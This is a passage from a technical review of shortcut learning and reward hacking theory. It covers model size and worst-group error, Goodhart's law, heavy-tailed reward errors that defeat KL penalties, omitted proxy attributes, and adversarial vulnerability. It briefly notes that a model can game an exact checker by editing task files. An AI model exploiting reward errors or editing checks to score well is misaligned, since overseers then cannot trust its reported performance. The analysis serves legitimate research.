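Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about model size. They studied regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. Their majority and minority groups have the same kinds of inputs, and the correct output is a weighted sum of those inputs, with different weights for each group. They used a random features model, which passes the inputs through a layer of fixed random weights and trains only the weights applied to that layer's outputs. Such a model can have more parameters without any change to its inputs.

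Maity and colleagues derived a formula for the minority's error when the numbers of inputs, examples and parameters are all large. In the overparameterized range, the error fell or stayed level as they added parameters, for every majority share and pair of rules they plotted. They inferred this trend from the curves because the formula is too complicated to show it directly.

The disagreement with Sagawa and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Maity and colleagues didn't use reweighting, so their small models had no benefit from it that larger models could lose. Their setup also has no separate spurious feature. In a plain linear model with little noise in the outputs, extra parameters made predictions for the minority worse. In classification with random features, the effect depended on the angle between the two groups' weights. More parameters helped the minority when the angle was acute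 and hurt it when the angle was obtuse. An obtuse angle means that evidence for a label in one group tends to count against it in the other, and a strong shortcut creates a similar conflict. Maity and colleagues also warn against treating size as a remedy, because the minority's error can fall and still remain high.

### Small weights spread across correlated features

A penalty on large weights is enough to make a model rely on a spurious feature, even without memorization. Suppose the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, and a core number and a spurious number are nearly always equal. A weight of 1 on the core number alone gives a penalty of 1, while a weight of 0.5 on each number gives nearly the same predictions with a penalty of only 0.5.

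Bombari and Mondelli calculated the size of this effect for ridge regression, which minimizes the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Each input has d core numbers and d spurious ones, and only the core numbers determine the label, apart from noise. They measure reliance with the covariance C from the core-feature swap described earlier. With no penalty and enough examples, C is 0 on average over the label noise. With a penalty, when d and the number of examples n are both large and of similar order, C is close to

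θᵀ Σ (Σ + τI)⁻¹ P_s Σ θ.

Here θ is the vector of true weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, I is the identity matrix, and P_s keeps the spurious numbers and sets the rest to zero. The quantity τ is the positive solution of

1 − λ/τ = (1/n) tr[(Σ + τI)⁻¹ Σ],

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It works as the penalty's real strength once the limited amount of data is taken into account, and it rises with λ.

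The formula becomes much simpler if every input has variance 1 and each core number has a correlation of ρ with one spurious number and none with the rest. Then

C = ρ²τ / ((1 + τ)² − ρ²).

With ρ = 0.8, C is 0 at τ = 0, about 0.11 at τ = 0.1, 0.20 at τ = 0.6 and about 0.05 at τ = 10. Reliance on the spurious feature rises with the penalty as the weights spread out, then falls when the penalty is strong enough to shrink all the outputs toward zero.

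Engineers usually choose λ to minimize error on ordinary test data. Bombari and Mondelli proved that if the core numbers are uncorrelated with equal variance and there are enough examples per input, the λ that minimizes this error lies in the range where C is positive and still rising. A moderate penalty reduces the harm done by noise, and the spurious feature helps prediction on ordinary test data, so tuning for ordinary accuracy selects a model that relies on that feature to some degree.

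Their formula also defines "simplicity" for data with many dimensions. A spurious feature is simple if most of its variation lies in a few directions, as with a background that is mostly blue. When Bombari and Mondelli altered the backgrounds of boat and truck pictures to spread the variation more evenly, reliance on the background fell.

### What happens when parameters far outnumber examples

Bombari and Mondelli then turned to random-features models with p parameters. They proved that when p is much larger than n, such a model gives almost the same predictions as ridge regression on the original inputs, with an effective penalty of

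λ̃ = (2d/n) × (μ̃²/μ₁²) + (2d/p) × (λ/μ₁²).

The total number of inputs is 2d. The constants μ₁² and μ̃² measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the activation function, the fixed curve that the model applies to each random feature. The proof assumes that this curve is symmetric about the origin, like the S-shaped function tanh.

The number of parameters, p, appears only in the second term, which shrinks as p grows. For tanh, the ratio μ̃²/μ₁² is about 0.1 and μ₁² is about 0.4. With these values, 800 inputs, 2,000 examples and λ = 0.1, the first term is 0.04. With 20,000 parameters the second term is 0.01, for a total of 0.05. With 200,000 parameters the total is 0.041, and adding more parameters cannot bring it below 0.04. If λ = 0, the total does not depend on the number of parameters.

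The first term still depends on the ratio of inputs to examples, so halving the number of examples to 1,000 or doubling the number of inputs doubles it to 0.08. On the Gaussian data that Bombari and Mondelli tested, C was still rising at penalties of this size, so either change should increase reliance on the spurious feature. Adding parameters should reduce that reliance very slightly.

That result is compatible with Sagawa's theorem, despite appearances, because the two cover different comparisons. Sagawa and colleagues compared models that can't memorize with models that can. Bombari and Mondelli's formula applies only once p is far above n, not while p is still approaching that range. Together, the results suggest that any harm from size comes mainly as a model gains the ability to fit all its training data, and that growing much further changes little. The simulated worst-group error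 that leveled off near 55 percent is consistent with this.

The dimensionality result is also limited, because the exact formula for C assumes that the data vary appreciably in every direction. Enlarging a photograph, for example, would not count as doubling d.

### How more data can change the rule

In the compression account of Marty and colleagues, the amount of data determines which rule gives the shortest total description. In the earlier example, the bird rule began to give a shorter total than the background rule at 2,000 images. Suppose a third rule also recognizes which camera took each picture and uses that as a clue. If it takes another 20,000 bits to describe and saves another tenth of a bit per image, it begins to give the shortest total at 200,000 images. The reliable bird rule then gives the shortest total only between 2,000 and 200,000 images.

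To test this, Marty and colleagues measured the length of a rule by training a network on data in which only one feature was informative and adding up its excess error before it had learned that feature. On this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. They then predicted the dataset size at which networks would switch features. Across their variations of the colored-digit task, the predicted and actual sizes had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden switch because it covers only rules that use one feature at a time, but the networks switched gradually.

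This account has no term for the number of parameters, so model size matters only if it changes how quickly a network learns each feature. A larger network could learn the core feature, the shortcut or both from fewer examples.

### Networks that learn their own features

Linear and random-features models use features that stay fixed during training. A neural network also adjusts its hidden layer, the units between input and output, so it can favor a shortcut for a different reason. It can come to rely on a simple feature because it learns that feature first.

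Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, studied networks with one hidden layer that start from very small weights. They proved that early in training, the units that come to matter line up in a few directions, which depend on the data and not on the number of units. Data with four clusters has four such directions. The chance that a network with m units misses at least one of them is at most about 4 × (3/4)^m, which is 23 percent with 10 units and 1.3 percent with 20. Beyond that, extra units mostly duplicate existing ones. When they trained a network with 4,096 units on such data, nearly all the units lined up in those four directions.

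The duplication can get worse with longer training. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained a network on images that paired a digit with a photograph, either of which revealed the label, then tested how well its internal features could identify the photographs when shown alone. Accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points between the 64th and 256th pass through the data. Their theory predicts this kind of loss, since late training amplifies the simple features that already fit the data.

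*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows the competition between a shortcut and a core feature step by step. Each of the d inputs is 1 or −1. The core feature is whether the first two inputs differ, which determines the label, so neither input predicts the label alone. The shortcut is a third input that agrees with the label in all but a small minority of cases. The network sees new examples at every step, so memorizing old ones doesn't help.

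At first, both features grow at similar percentage rates, but the steady push toward the core feature is smaller than the push toward the shortcut by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs. The factor is 10 with 100 inputs and 100 with 10,000. The shortcut pulls ahead, and soon the network classifies the majority with confidence. Confident correct answers produce almost no corrections, so the core feature stops growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if the minority's share shrinks quickly enough as d increases, accuracy approaches 100 percent on the majority and 0 on the minority. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the core feature without the shortcut. A higher input dimension gives the shortcut a longer head start, but this kind of failure does not require spare capacity, because the proof covers a wide range of network widths.

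The outcome is less bleak when the minority's share stays fixed. In simulations with 100 inputs, some units eventually learned the core feature if the minority was large enough. LaBonte and Muthukumar estimated the speed with a simplified model of a single unit, in which the core feature grows at a rate of

2q(1 − q) log((1 − q)/q)

for a minority share q. The rate is about 0.40 when q is 10 percent and 0.09 when it is 1 percent, so the rarer exceptions slow learning by a factor of more than four. The shortcut remained in other units even after the network had learned the core feature. Experiments in *Complexity Matters* (2024) had found the same separation into two groups of units, and also that simpler shortcuts slowed the learning of core features.

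The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, also affects how strongly training favors the simple feature. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared standard gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimizer that learns different features at more even rates. The task was to classify digits marked with a spurious pixel. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright. The choice of optimizer can therefore change how much a network depends on a shortcut, even if its size stays the same.

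### Pretraining and the quality of the core feature

All of this theory concerns models that start from random weights. Most large models are instead pretrained on a broad collection of data before they are trained on the task. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description of complex features, because the network already contains part of it. A core feature could then give the shorter overall description with fewer examples. The same reasoning applies to unreliable complex cues, if pretraining has made those easier to recognize too.

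In the counting example, with 3,000 examples and 300 exceptions, the shortcut has to memorize 300 examples however good the core feature is. If a larger or better pretrained network lowers the core feature's error from 15.9 percent to 5 percent, the core rule has to memorize only 150 examples instead of 476, which is fewer than the shortcut. Extra parameters can't improve the core feature this way in a random-features model, because they only add more random combinations of the same inputs. In a real network, they may make memorization easier and also make the core feature less noisy, and these theorems don't determine which effect is larger.

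## The theory of why rewards over many dimensions can be exploited

A policy can exploit a learned reward even if the reward model has not picked up any single misleading feature. The 2016 conjecture concerned extreme values along one dimension, but small errors along many dimensions can have a similar effect, because a policy that searches for the highest score can exploit them all at once.

### Many small errors

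Suppose the true reward for an action x is w · x, a weighted sum of the d numbers that describe the action, and the vector of true weights w has length 1. A reward model has learned each weight with an independent error of standard deviation σ = 0.1. The optimizer can choose any x of length 1 or less. It chooses the one with the highest learned score, which points in the direction of the learned weights. When d is large,

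learned score ≈ √(1 + σ²d)

true score ≈ 1 / √(1 + σ²d).

With 100 dimensions, the optimizer's choice has a learned score of about 1.41 and a true score of about 0.71. With 10,000 dimensions, the learned score is about 10.05 and the true score about 0.10, although the best possible true score is still 1. For a random action of length 1, the errors in the learned reward mostly cancel out and typically change the score by about 0.1. But the optimizer's choice lines up with all of the errors, so with 10,000 dimensions they add 9.95 to the learned score.

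This happens only if the error per dimension stays fixed as dimensions are added. If the error fell from 0.1 to 0.01 as the number of dimensions rose from 100 to 10,000, the scores would stay at 1.41 and 0.71. In ordinary linear regression with uncorrelated inputs and plenty of data, the total squared error is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. In this setting, a reward over more dimensions is therefore easier to exploit if the training data do not grow too.

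The 10,000-dimensional reward model would also do poorly when tested on random actions, where its scores have a correlation of only 0.10 with the true reward, compared with 0.71 for the 100-dimensional model.

The true reward shrinks toward zero as the number of dimensions grows, but it doesn't become negative. A random action earns 0 on average, so even the action chosen with 10,000 dimensions is slightly better than a random one. Under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, this is reward hacking only if the base policy already earned more than 0.10. Small independent errors alone are not enough to make the chosen action worse than a random one.

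### Signal plus noise

The linear example illustrates Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this can happen. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so selecting for the proxy also selects for noise, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches cases outside the range where the correlation held. In causal Goodhart, someone raises a proxy that is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, for instance by padding an answer because good answers tend to be long. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with a different goal manipulates the proxy.

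The linear example is regressional, and a standard formula describes this case. Write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward, with mean μ, and X is an error with mean 0. If V and X are independent and both normally distributed, then

E[V | U = u] = μ + (u − μ) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

If the two variances are equal, half of any extra score is real. In the linear example, V has variance 1/d and X has variance 0.01 across random actions of length 1, so the real share is 1/2 with 100 dimensions and 1/101 with 10,000. Multiplying the learned scores by these shares gives 0.71 and 0.10 again.

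The real share is never negative, so under these assumptions a higher proxy reward always means a higher expected true reward. But in experiments on learned reward models, true reward has risen and then fallen, so at least one of the assumptions must fail in practice.

### Rare, very large errors

One possibility is that the errors aren't normally distributed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied heavy-tailed errors, for which large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decline. They proved that if such an error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then

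E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

When the error has a heavy tail, selecting for an extremely high score is no better than not selecting at all, because the score almost always comes from an extreme error. The proof requires a slightly stronger property than heavy tails. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does, and the true reward has no upper limit, selecting for higher scores raises the expected true reward without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports an even worse outcome than no improvement. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

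Engineers often try to prevent overoptimization by penalizing KL divergence from the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. Suppose that under the starting policy, the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. A policy that raises the chance of rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1 percent gains about 15 in average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the chance of rewards above 1,000,000 to 0.001 percent gains the same 15 at a divergence of only about 0.0003. So a policy can stay arbitrarily close to its starting behavior while its proxy reward rises without limit. This doesn't work with an exponential tail, because gaining 10 in the same way requires a divergence of about 10, however high the threshold.

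Light tails are not a guarantee either, because the error may depend on the true reward. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward V is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from cases where V is in that range and the error is large. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the expected true reward as 0, but it is actually 1, because V tends to be near the top of the range when the score is very high. With either limit, the expected true reward stops improving however high the score goes.

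Adding dimensions has two opposite effects on the tails of the total error. A sum of many small independent errors tends toward a normal distribution, which has light tails. But each new dimension adds another chance of an extreme error. If every dimension had an independent 0.1 percent chance of an extreme error, the chance of at least one would be about 10 percent with 100 dimensions and over 99.99 percent with 10,000. One extreme error may be enough for reward hacking, provided the policy finds the output that has it. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), maximizing a proxy can lead to reward hacking if a single bad output scores higher than the best one.

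Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two real reward models and mostly found light ones. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token strings with extreme scores. Using the best one in 1 percent of answers would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it could have missed worse ones. Still, these results give no evidence that heavy tails are the usual cause of overoptimization.

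### Attributes that the reward leaves out

A reward can also cause harm by leaving out something that competes with what it includes. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled a person who values L attributes and a proxy reward that depends on only J of them. More of any attribute is better, but all of them use limited resources.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true reward is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each and the other two at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources toward those two, the true total first rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and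 engagement are 7.07 each and diversity and well-being are zero. The proxy rises the whole time, from 6 to 14.1.

The loss stops there only because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero in this version. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under two conditions, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes the true reward below any chosen level, whatever the optimization algorithm. The first condition is that moving far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to allow such a loss.

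This theorem depends on how many of the things people value are left out of the reward, which has no necessary connection to the number of pixels or tokens in an input. Leaving out one attribute in a thousand is enough to make the reward exploitable if that attribute can fall without limit. If no attribute can fall below zero, the share omitted matters more. When the recommender example is extended to L attributes and the proxy includes J of them, the system reaches √(J/L) of the best possible total. That is 71 percent when the proxy includes two of four attributes, 14 percent for two of 100, and 99.5 percent for 99 of 100.

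*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds on a 1991 economics result by Holmström and Milgrom that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. It concludes that reward hacking is inevitable whenever the true objective has more dimensions than the evaluation. That seems too strong, because Skalse and colleagues' proxy, which rewarded cleaning two of three rooms, was incomplete but never reversed the owner's ranking. Omissions do harm when the agent can gain proxy reward by sacrificing what was omitted. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that raising the proxy becomes safe if the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant. This would be hard in practice, since designers often don't know what they have omitted.

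### Directions the training data do not cover

The 10,000-dimensional reward model failed a test on random actions, but an equally exploitable model can pass its tests if the test data vary in only a few dimensions. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyzes a linear model in which the learned and true rewards agree on k of d dimensions and may differ arbitrarily on the rest. Suppose the training and test data vary in only 100 of the 10,000 dimensions, and the learned weights are exactly right in those 100 but off by 0.1 in each of the other 9,900. The reward model gets a perfect score on the test data, but an optimizer that can use all the dimensions reaches a learned score of about 10 and a true score of about 0.10.

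The true reward can also become negative if it depends on dimensions that don't vary in the training data. Take two dimensions with true weights of 1 and −2, and training data that vary only in the first. If the reward model assigns the second a weight of 2, the optimizer's best action of length 1 has a learned score of 2.24 and a true score of −1.34. This is an example of extremal Goodhart caused by a single badly wrong weight.

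*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a bound on how large such errors can be. Let h be the vector of features that a reward model extracts from an answer, Σ the covariance of those features before reinforcement learning, and B a limit on the average squared error over the answers from that stage. Then

|error on h| ≤ √B × √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h).

The bound allows larger errors in directions where the data vary little. If the features' variance is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a step of the same length allows ten times as much error in the second direction. Even for answers like those in the data, hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h averages d when the features have mean 0. The largest possible error on a typical answer is therefore about 10√B with 100 features and 100√B with 10,000. Most answers will have much smaller errors, but a policy that searches for high scores will tend to find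 the answers that the reward model overrates.

### Image size and adversarial examples

The most direct evidence on input dimension comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, explained why larger images might be easier to attack. Consider one unit connected to d pixel values. Networks usually start training with weights of about 1/√d, to keep the size of the unit's output stable. An attacker who changes every pixel value by ε in the most harmful direction then changes the output by about

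d × ε × 1/√d = ε√d.

They proved that untrained networks of many common designs follow the same rule. Architecture makes almost no difference, so the theory predicts an effect from input dimension but not from model size.

To test this after training, they enlarged 32×32-pixel photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset to 64, 128 and 256 pixels on each side by copying pixels. The networks for each size had the same number of parameters. Accuracy on ordinary images did not depend on image size, but larger images made the networks more vulnerable to attack. The networks' sensitivity to pixel changes rose in proportion to √d, which implies an eightfold increase from the smallest images to the largest. The effect weakened and eventually disappeared with stronger adversarial training, in which a network also trains on attacked images, but the strongest training also reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

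Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, ran a similar experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but asked what the best possible classifier could do. Suppose a change of length ε can fool every classifier on the original digits with a certain probability. They proved that copying each pixel into a b × b block raises that length to bε. The length of the image also grows by a factor of b, so the change stays the same size relative to the image. Ordinary classifiers became more vulnerable on enlarged digits, which they attributed to weak training. With adversarial training, the change needed to fool a classifier doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts.

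Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The photographs were far easier to attack, so the researchers concluded that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of pixels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute more of the vulnerability to the networks, but both groups agree that adding copied pixels need not make a well-trained classifier more vulnerable.

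Real images contain more detail at higher resolution, as well as more pixels. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on three datasets of seeds, food and AI-generated pictures. They shrank the same images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on each side and measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed for 90 percent of attacks to succeed. From the smallest size to the largest, the required change fell about sixfold for the most robust networks on the food images and more than twentyfold on the AI-generated ones. The task for the AI-generated images was to identify which program had made each one, which may depend on faint details.

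The result depends partly on how one measures a change. For the most robust food classifiers, the total length of the change needed rose by a factor of about 2.65, because there were 39 times as many pixels. But if the larger images had been enlarged copies, Shafahi's theorem would predict a factor of 6.25 for the best possible classifiers. By that standard, the high-resolution classifiers were more vulnerable. The size of the network's input can't be the only reason, since one of the four designs resized every image to 224 pixels and also became more vulnerable. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not determine whether the cause is geometry, the data or the networks.

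This evidence applies to reward models only indirectly. An attacker can usually calculate how each pixel affects the output and adjust the image accordingly, while a reinforcement learning policy usually sees only scores and has to learn behavior that works across many inputs. The policy also may not be able to change every dimension that the reward model reads. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) separates the number of dimensions an attacker can change from the total number by limiting attacks to some of the directions in an image of about 150,000 dimensions. For a reward model, the number of directions in which a policy can change the input is probably more relevant than the input's full size.

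### The proxy compression hypothesis

Wang and colleagues call their account of reward hacking as compression the proxy compression hypothesis. Let z stand for everything that people care about in an answer. The true reward is some function f(z), while the evaluator gives a score

e = C(z),

where C discards part of the information. Wang and colleagues also argue that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other in ways that preserve the evaluator's blind spots.

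The true reward f(z) is also one number, so reducing many qualities to one number can't be the whole problem. The reduction does harm only when C gives equal scores to answers that f ranks differently, or ranks answers in a different order from f. The arithmetic check in Countdown-Code, for example, returns 0 or 1, but it is exact, so a model can cheat only by editing the task's files.

A narrower version of the hypothesis has some support. According to *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adding up several valid rewards with fixed weights can steer training toward whichever is easiest to raise. For example, one answer might score 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for style, and another 0.5 and 0.8. With equal weights, the less accurate answer wins, 1.3 to 1.2, even though every score is correct. *General Preference Reinforcement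 Learning* (2026) makes a related criticism of methods that learn several rewards but train each policy on a weighted sum, and proposes keeping the dimensions separate during training.

The hypothesis is hard to refute because almost any hack can be described afterward as a blind spot created by compression. A fair test would have to specify in advance which information the evaluator discards. Researchers could then train the same policy on a single score and on several separate scores, using the same human judgments and the same amount of optimization. It would count against compression as the main cause if separate scores did not reduce hacking, or if hacks were no more common among answers that received the same single score. A second test could keep the evaluator fixed throughout training. If hacking were just as common, the hypothesis would not need to include adaptation between policy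 and evaluator.

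## Experiments with image and text classifiers of different sizes

Sagawa and colleagues enlarged two image classifiers and found that worst-group error rose while average error fell. The theorem about memorizing exceptions came from an attempt to explain this result. Other researchers have since enlarged classifiers and found no harm, or even an improvement. Differences in what training minimized, and in whether the networks started from random or pretrained weights, account for most of the disagreement.

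### Blond men and waterbirds on land

Sagawa and colleagues used the bird dataset, known as Waterbirds, and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The CelebA task is to decide whether a person has blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature because few of the blond people are men. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), who later ran similar experiments, report in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* that only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

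The researchers varied the size of the two classifiers in different ways. For CelebA, they trained a ten-layer network from scratch and varied its width, which sets the number of units in each layer, from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they used a pretrained network, ResNet-18, to convert each photograph into a fixed list of numbers, then trained a random-features model with 1 to 10,000 features on those lists. The larger Waterbirds models therefore had more combinations of the same information.

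Training used reweighting, which minimizes the average over all examples of

(1 / p_g) × loss,

where p_g is the share of the training data that belongs to the example's group. An image of a blond man gets a weight of about 117. This only works if someone has labeled every training image with its group.

The CelebA network of width 1 had a worst-group error of 25.6 percent on test images. Networks wide enough to classify every training image correctly had worst-group errors above 60 percent, which is worse than guessing. On Waterbirds, the best model had only 90 random features and a worst-group error of 26.6 percent, while no overparameterized model did better than 42.4 percent. The large models had their highest error rates on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, even though they had classified every training example from those groups correctly, apparently by memorizing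 them.

A strong penalty on large weights stopped the large models from fitting every training image and reversed much of the increase in their worst-group error. With this penalty, a small network still did best on CelebA, but on Waterbirds worst-group error seemed to fall as the models grew. So the number of parameters may matter less here than whether a model fits all of its training data.

### Simulations in which size helps

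To find the conditions behind the effect, Sagawa and colleagues turned to the simulated data described earlier, in which balanced groups made greater size helpful. With a 90 percent majority, the result depended on

r = σ²_core / σ²_spu,

the noise in the core feature relative to the noise in the spurious one. They held σ²_core at 100 and varied only σ²_spu, so the best possible rule based on the core feature was equally good throughout. Small models beat large ones only when r was about 1 or more, meaning that the spurious feature was at least as clean as the core feature. When the spurious feature was noisier than that, greater size helped the worst group.

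The small models' worst-group error hardly changed with r, presumably because reweighting made them rely on the core feature at every value of r. A larger majority share did increase their error. As a check, the researchers replaced the signal in the spurious feature with noise, and an overparameterized model then had the lowest worst-group error. Extra parameters increased worst-group error only when the data contained a clean shortcut with few exceptions.

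### Discarding most of the data

Sagawa and colleagues found that discarding examples from the larger groups worked better than reweighting for overparameterized models, whereas earlier work on imbalanced data had found reweighting at least as effective. They removed images at random until all four groups were the size of the smallest, which left about 5,500 CelebA images, or 3.4 percent of the dataset, and about 220 bird images. Worst-group error now fell on both datasets as the models grew. An overparameterized CelebA network reached a worst-group error of 15.1 percent and an average error of 11.1 percent, compared with 25.6 and 11.3 percent for the small network trained on all the images with reweighting.

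The counting argument explains why training on the balanced subset works where reweighting fails, but training on the subset also raises average error. With ordinary training on all the images, the widest CelebA network had an average error of 4.6 percent, less than half that of the network trained on the balanced subset.

### Larger models without reweighting

Pham and colleagues studied the effect of model size when the groups are unlabeled. They used ordinary training throughout and varied the depth and width of several kinds of image network and of BERT, a language model they trained to classify text. The text task was MultiNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nobody" are far more common in contradictions, so negation is a spurious feature.

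Networks that started from random weights had about the same worst-group error at every size. Larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, a 152-layer pretrained network had about 18 percent lower worst-group error than an 18-layer one. On two CelebA tasks, size made little difference even with pretraining.

Pham and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of only 39.5 percent on Waterbirds under ordinary training. They compare this with 84.6 percent for group DRO, a method from the 2019 Waterbirds paper that concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss. The gap was smaller on MultiNLI, with 67.5 percent under ordinary training and 77.7 percent for group DRO.

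None of this contradicts the 2020 results, in which larger models did worse only with reweighting. Under ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues found worst-group errors above 50 percent on CelebA and around 44 percent on Waterbirds at every size. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes overparameterized models as more susceptible to shortcuts but does not mention reweighting.

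Pretraining probably explains why some of Pham's larger models improved. The 2020 Waterbirds models all took the output of the same ResNet-18 as input, whereas a pretrained 152-layer network can represent the bird better. Under the counting argument, a less noisy core feature leaves the model fewer examples to memorize.

### How much pretraining is enough

The amount of pretraining data also seems to matter. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, trained vision transformers on Waterbirds without reweighting. These networks divide an image into patches and relate every patch to all the others. Some had been pretrained on 1.3 million images and others on 12.8 million.

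| Parameters | Worst-group accuracy after 1.3 million images | Worst-group accuracy after 12.8 million images |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 million | 41.8% | 71.7% |
| 21.8 million | 46.7% | 85.5% |
| 86.1 million | 44.6% | 89.3% |

Size clearly helped only after the larger pretraining. Part of that improvement arose because the smallest model couldn't fit its training images and got only 81.6 percent right in its worst training group. The two larger models fit all of theirs, and the difference between them was about 4 points, with standard deviations of 1 to 2 points over three runs. The two pretraining recipes also differed in how they artificially varied the images, so the number of images may not be the only reason the results differed.

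Ghosal and colleagues also placed each bird on a water background and on a land background to see whether the model's answer changed. Among birds that the model had classified correctly, the largest transformer pretrained on the larger dataset gave the same answer on both backgrounds for 93.9 percent, and the smallest for 77.6 percent. When pretrained on the smaller dataset, all three sizes scored between 71 and 75 percent. These scores are more direct evidence than worst-group accuracy that the better models relied less on the background.

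Convolutional networks, an older design, followed a similar pattern. After the larger pretraining, worst-group accuracy rose with size from 75.1 to 80.5 percent, but after the smaller pretraining, the largest network did worst.

### Balancing the classes

Even pretrained models can get worse with size if the classes are unbalanced. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained six sizes of a pretrained image network and five of BERT, ranging from 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. They balanced the classes, such as landbirds and waterbirds, instead of the groups, so they needed no labels for the spurious feature. With a suitable balancing method, worst-group accuracy generally rose with size, by as much as 12 points among models that fit all their training data and 40 points among models that did not.

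Without balancing, or with an unsuitable balancing method, worst-group accuracy stayed level or fell as models grew. The declines were clearest on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled as toxic or not, where the spurious feature is any mention of certain identity groups.

The suitable method depends on whether the rare examples belong to the smaller or the larger class. In CelebA, the rare group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class. Discarding some images of people with other hair colors kept every blond man and raised their share of the data, and worst-group accuracy improved. Waterbirds has about 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird, and one of its rare groups, landbirds on water, belongs to the larger class. Discarding landbirds at random cut that group from roughly 184 images to 56, and worst-group accuracy fell.

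The alternative is to train on examples from the smaller class more often. With this method, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during long training runs. LaBonte and colleagues believe the models overfit the few rare examples repeated in training.

Sagawa and colleagues reweighted the groups in their 2020 experiments, but the later paper describes those experiments as ordinary training on unbalanced classes. The two papers therefore agree more than that description suggests. In both, emphasizing rare examples failed in models that could memorize them, while removing common examples worked when it left the rare groups intact.

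The effect of model size still varies by dataset. When LaBonte and colleagues repeated Pham's image experiments with balanced classes, increasing model size became more beneficial on Waterbirds. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy at every size but didn't change the trend. A newer network design did improve with size on the same data. On CivilComments, accuracy fell slightly once models were large enough to fit all the training examples, while on Waterbirds and CelebA it kept rising. The researchers suggest that the ratio r from the 2020 simulations may be more favorable in the image datasets, but they leave a full explanation to later work. The ratio is hard to measure in real photographs or comments, unlike in a simulation, where it is easy to set.

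### Changing the preferred feature at a fixed size

Design choices other than size can also change which feature a network uses. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang et al., 2025) tested this on collages that join a handwritten digit from MNIST and a photograph from CIFAR-10. In the training images, both halves indicated the correct class out of ten. In each test, only one half indicated the class, and the other was random. When only the photograph did, a standard network was right about 10 percent of the time, the same as guessing, so it had relied entirely on the digits.

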